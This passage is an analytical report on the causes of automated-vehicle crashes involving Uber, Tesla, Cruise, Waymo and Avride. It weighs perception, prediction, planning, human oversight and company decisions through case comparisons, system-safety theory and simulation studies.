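In the last group, other drivers' mistakes, such as running a red light, were the main factor. But in many cases the automated car failed to drive defensively. Some cars detected a vehicle backing out of a driveway and hit it without slowing or sounding the horn. Others hit the doors of parked cars as drivers opened them. The slides for Cummings (2025), in *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, classify rear-end crashes under perception and unexpected actions under planning.

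The low figure for missed objects fits the recall filings, in which companies usually report that the car had detected the object. The high figure for imaginary objects is less certain because much of the data came from Standing General Order reports, which rarely include the logs that would show what the software had detected. A car might brake hard because of a real hazard, a wrong prediction (as in the Cruise left turn), or a fault. Cummings herself had earlier called the cause of "phantom braking" a mystery.

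Another difficulty is that pooled percentages for "automated cars" in this period mainly describe the software of two companies, Waymo and Cruise, and Cruise has since closed its robotaxi service. IIHS researchers studied 736 crashes and judged 159 serious enough to report to the police. Of those 159, 139 involved Waymo or Cruise. The researchers also found that, per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars.

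That last result and Cummings's finding that crashes from behind made up about twice the share they do among human drivers can both be true. Suppose such crashes make up a quarter of the human total of 4.06 per million miles, or about 1.0. A rate 40% lower is 0.6, which is 48% of Waymo's total of 1.28. The share is higher for Waymo because its cars avoid even more of the other kinds of crashes. Waymo's figures don't rule out fault by other companies' cars, and NHTSA was investigating Zoox's sudden braking when Cummings's study appeared.

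Coders can also reach different results by asking different questions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* sorted Waymo's crashes by who hit whom. In one group of 12 crashes, somebody hit a moving Waymo car. Three of these involved another driver turning left across its path, and four involved an oncoming vehicle crossing into its lane. Sorting crashes this way helps assign fault, but it can't show whether a more defensive robotaxi would have avoided the collision. The crash descriptions also came from Waymo.

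*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) used videos of automated driving instead of company reports. The researchers trained a statistical model to recognise several types of minor incident, then calculated how much each variable raised or lowered the model's estimate. Computer-vision errors were among the three most important variables for three types of incident, and mattered most for those involving obstacles. Unsuitable routes and lane changes contributed to lane incidents and traffic violations. These results support both the perception and planning explanations, but the calculations measure association within a model, and a video can't show what the software detected.

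Language models could make this kind of sorting much faster. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used one model to explain each failure from video and another to group the explanations. They first tested the method on robots' failures at kitchen tasks, whose causes experts had already recorded. The best model's explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones, as judged by the model that did the grouping. For driving, they used dashcam videos of crashes without expert labels, so they could check whether the categories were coherent but not whether the causes were right.

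A classification also depends on which facts the coder picks from a long investigation. *Savvy* (2024), a proposal for safer vehicle software, lists two potential causes of the Tempe crash: disabled safety systems and a braking decision that came 4.7 seconds after the first detection. It leaves out that the software would discard a pedestrian's movement history. A researcher who counted causes from that list would record the delay but miss the prediction fault that helped cause it.

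### Several inadequate controls

Naming a single root cause usually means choosing one event in a sequence, often the last one before the impact. Cummings points out that NHTSA described the driver's error as the last event in the causal chain and warned readers not to interpret it as the cause. People still often cite the agency's report for the statistic that drivers cause 94% of crashes.

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed an alternative that treats safety as a problem of control. The software controls the car, a driver or operator supervises the software, managers supervise the operator, and a regulator sets conditions for the company. For each of them, an analyst asks:

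1. What was this control supposed to prevent?
2. What information did the person or software have?
3. What did they do, and why did it seem reasonable at the time?
4. Who was supposed to notice if the control stopped working?

For the Tempe crash, the fourth question leads from the operator to the managers who seldom checked the cabin recordings, and then to the state, which did not require the company to submit an application. The analysis identifies several inadequate controls, each of which someone could have improved.

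*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, beginning with "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Tesla's early emergency braking shows why it is not sufficient. At Williston the system worked as designed, but Tesla hadn't designed it for crossing lorries. The Cruise crash shows why high reliability may not be necessary. The software misjudged where the car had hit the woman, but a rule to stay put after any such impact would still have prevented the dragging.

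Cummings uses a related picture in *Are we there yet?*, on a slide titled "The Embedded AI Swiss Cheese Model". In the original Swiss cheese model, by the psychologist James Reason, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The picture can mislead if readers assume the slices are independent. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times fail together once in 10,000. But if the second fails half the time when the first does, for instance because operators have come to trust the software, both safeguards fail once in 200 times.

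System-based analysis also has weaknesses. An analyst can keep adding factors, the method doesn't rank them, and a company can use a long list to make its own part look small. Asking whether a crash would have happened without a particular factor doesn't solve this, because the answer is no for many factors. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) accepts that the Cruise crash would not have happened without the hit-and-run driver, but also points out that the robotaxi failed to predict the Nissan's collision with the woman. A more practical way to rank factors is to ask which change would prevent the most other crashes at a reasonable cost.

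### Ten cases compared

The table applies the five causes to ten cases. "Found" means the NTSB or NHTSA reported the weakness, even in a preliminary document. "Stated" means the manufacturer or a consultant it hired reported it. "Inferred" means the weakness follows from the published evidence, although none of these sources reported it as a cause. "Unknown" includes parts of the system that may have worked properly.

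| Case | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Human oversight | Company decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Found: changing class | Found: history discarded | Found: braking held back | Found: operator looking down | Found: poor safety culture |
| Tesla Autopilot, Delray Beach, 2019 | Stated: inconsistent tracking | Inferred: crossing not predicted | Stated: no braking designed for crossing traffic | Found: inattentive driver | Found: use allowed on unsuitable roads |
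| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Stated: wrong point of impact | Inferred: nearby collision not expected | Stated: pulled over after impact | Unknown | Inferred: unsafe rule approved |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Unknown | Stated: wrong path | Inferred: relied on the prediction | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Stated: low damage score | Unknown | Inferred: relied on the score | Unknown | Inferred: testing missed the fault |
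| Tesla FSD, red lights, to 2025 | Inferred: some signals misread | Unknown | Inferred: set off on red | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tesla FSD, poor visibility, from 2023 | Found: vehicles missed or lost | Unknown | Unknown | Found: late or no warning | Inferred: relied on cameras alone |
| Waymo, Austin school bus, January 2026 | Inferred: unsure of the lamps | Unknown | Inferred: acted on one answer | Found: wrong remote answer | Inferred: fix too narrow |
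| Waymo, motorway construction zones, spring 2026 | Stated: some zones missed | Unknown | Stated: wrong priority | Unknown | Inferred: first measures too narrow |
| Avride, lane changes, to spring 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: confident wrong moves | Stated: too little time to react | Inferred: service continued during repairs |

Investigators or manufacturers established only 20 of the 50 entries. Another 14 are inferred, and 16 are unknown. The two cases with full NTSB investigations have no unknown entries, so part of the difference between simple and complicated crashes may come from how closely each crash was investigated.

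The entries for company decisions depend most on who wrote the account. The NTSB reported such decisions as causes in both of its full investigations. No manufacturer did so in any of the ten cases, although manufacturers often described faults in their software. A researcher who relied on recall filings would therefore find little support for company decisions as a cause, whether or not they were one. The NTSB may be too ready to find such causes, because its investigators routinely look for them and most organisations have some weaknesses.

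Perception is listed as a factor in eight of the ten cases, but few of them involved the unusual objects on which it is said to be weakest. The cars had to deal with a pedestrian, lorries, a utility pole, traffic lights and a school bus. In Tempe and San Francisco, and in the cases involving the pickup and the pole, the cars detected the person or object but then got something else about it wrong. Weak perception better explains the cases in poor visibility, where the objects were ordinary but the scene was hard to see.

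The pickup travelling at an angle and the woman thrown from another car are good examples of rare situations, but the repeated failures involved less rare ones. School buses stop at the same times every weekday, and Waymo's cars kept passing them after the company knew about the problem and had data from dozens of cases. A lack of examples may have caused the first violations, but it doesn't explain the later ones well.

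Planning has the most entries, nine of ten, but this column is biased because planning is the last software stage to choose what the car does. Almost any crash therefore looks like a planning failure to someone who thinks the car should have driven more slowly. Only five of the nine entries come from investigators or manufacturers.

Those entries also don't all fit Cummings's description. Waymo's car in San Antonio, a case outside the table, acted on uncertain input when it detected water that might be too deep and drove into it anyway. Avride's system, however, made its wrong moves with high confidence. A planner that became cautious when confidence was low would have helped in San Antonio but not in Dallas or Austin, where Avride would first have needed reliable confidence estimates.

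Poor supervision explains fewer of the failures than the number of entries suggests. The operator in Tempe and the driver in Delray Beach stopped watching the road. But Avride's operators had too little time to react, FSD warned its drivers late or not at all, and the remote worker in Austin was answering a question rather than watching for a rare event. In the other robotaxi cases, nobody was on board to supervise, so inattention in the car can't have been the cause.

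If company decisions explain the failures, problems should return after hurried fixes, and they did with school buses and closed motorway lanes. Companies with similar technology should also have different records. Waymo and Cruise both used lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps in San Francisco, and Cruise crashed far more often. But the companies differed in both software and management, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

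### Why perception and planning need a joint test

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled perception and planning together. They use the term "driving policy" for the planner and any safety monitor that checks it. The car in their model is always in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at a junction, whether its speed exceeds 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. In the four states that require braking, perception can detect the hazard in time or late, and the policy can respond badly in either case.

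The researchers used recordings of human driving to estimate how often the car moves between states. They had no data for some of the most important failure rates, so they tried a range of assumed values and calculated the chance of a crash in 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving.

| What could fail | Assumed failure | Chance of a serious crash |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, with a perfect response to hazards detected in time | Overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 at first | 0.1% |
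| Driving policy, with perfect perception | Rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour | 1.2% |

When both detection and the policy could fail, the risk depended almost entirely on how often the policy failed after a correct detection. Making the policy up to 1,000 times worse after a late detection hardly changed the risk, because both then had to fail on the same hazard. In this model, a company that improved only its detection scores could leave most of the risk in place.

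The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. If the car met 100 hazards an hour, it would meet 910,000 in that time and initially overlook 910 of them. Yet in the model, the car has only about a 0.2% chance of any crash, serious or minor. That is one crash for every 400,000 or so overlooked hazards, which is very optimistic. At Delray Beach, detecting the lorry as it entered the lane would already have been too late. With a more realistic rate, perception would matter much more.

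The danger of a perception error depends on what the planner does. Suppose a car doesn't detect a stopped lorry until it is 40 metres away. At 25 mph, with a one-second delay and firm braking, the car stops in about 22 metres. At 65 mph it needs about 100 metres and hits the lorry. Both cars would get the same score on a test of the detector alone, but only the slower car's planner left enough room to stop.

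A planner that performs well on perfect data may fail on the data it actually gets. Uber's prediction software could have worked properly for pedestrians whose classification never changed. A company therefore has to test its planner with the errors its perception system makes.

### Similar outcomes from unrelated faults

Failures that look alike may have different causes. In the red-light violations, for example, Uber's mapping programs had failed to recognise signals, some Teslas seemed to stop and then set off, and a remote worker sent a Waymo car into a junction. Looking for one technical cause of all these violations would be a mistake.

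Experts can disagree about the fault in a single crash. Cummings writes that the Cruise car that hit an articulated bus in 2023 had estimated where the bus's rear was from the dimensions of a normal bus. She cites the crash as a warning about "model drift", in which a model becomes outdated as conditions change. But Cruise's chief executive said the software had recognised that the bus could bend and had relied on a prediction about its hidden front half. If Cummings is right, the software needed more training on local buses, but if Cruise is right, it needed to give more weight to what the sensors could still measure. Drift is also an odd explanation because Cruise had tested for years in San Francisco, where articulated buses are common.

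The two accounts do agree that the software gave an estimate priority over good sensor data about the rear of the bus. Different faults can share a missing safeguard in this way, and a simulation study supports the idea. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles crossed their path. The researchers corrupted the information that perception passed to the control software in 9,661 runs and left it alone in another 8,695.

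A simulation study tested six kinds of error. Missed objects, blind regions, imaginary objects, delays and errors in an object's angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A steady drift in position brought the cars closer together without a significant rise in collisions. The researchers didn't need to specify each error's cause, because the control software received the same wrong information whether the source was a dirty lens, a damaged sensor or a badly trained network. A safeguard where the control software receives that information could therefore protect against several unrelated faults. The results cover only one type of junction in one simulator, so the ranking of the errors may not hold elsewhere.

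In several of the crash records, a car stopped correctly and then set off too soon, which may be an example of such a shared weakness. Teslas did this at red lights, Waymo's cars did it beside school buses and after losing sight of a police officer, and the Cruise car did it with a woman underneath. The immediate causes differed and included a wrong answer from a remote worker, a blocked view and a misjudged impact.

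In most of these cases, it could have helped to require the car to stay stopped until there was positive evidence that the reason for stopping had ended. An officer's disappearance from view would not count as evidence, nor would a single answer that conflicted with the car's own cameras. This rule would leave more robotaxis stuck in traffic, and it would not have helped Herzberg or the drivers beside Avride's cars.

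The pattern could also be partly an illusion, because automated cars stop and set off again many times on an ordinary trip and the files contain only the restarts that went wrong. To find out whether setting off is unusually risky, a company would have to count all its cars' restarts, record why the car had stopped each time, and check how often that reason still applied when it moved.
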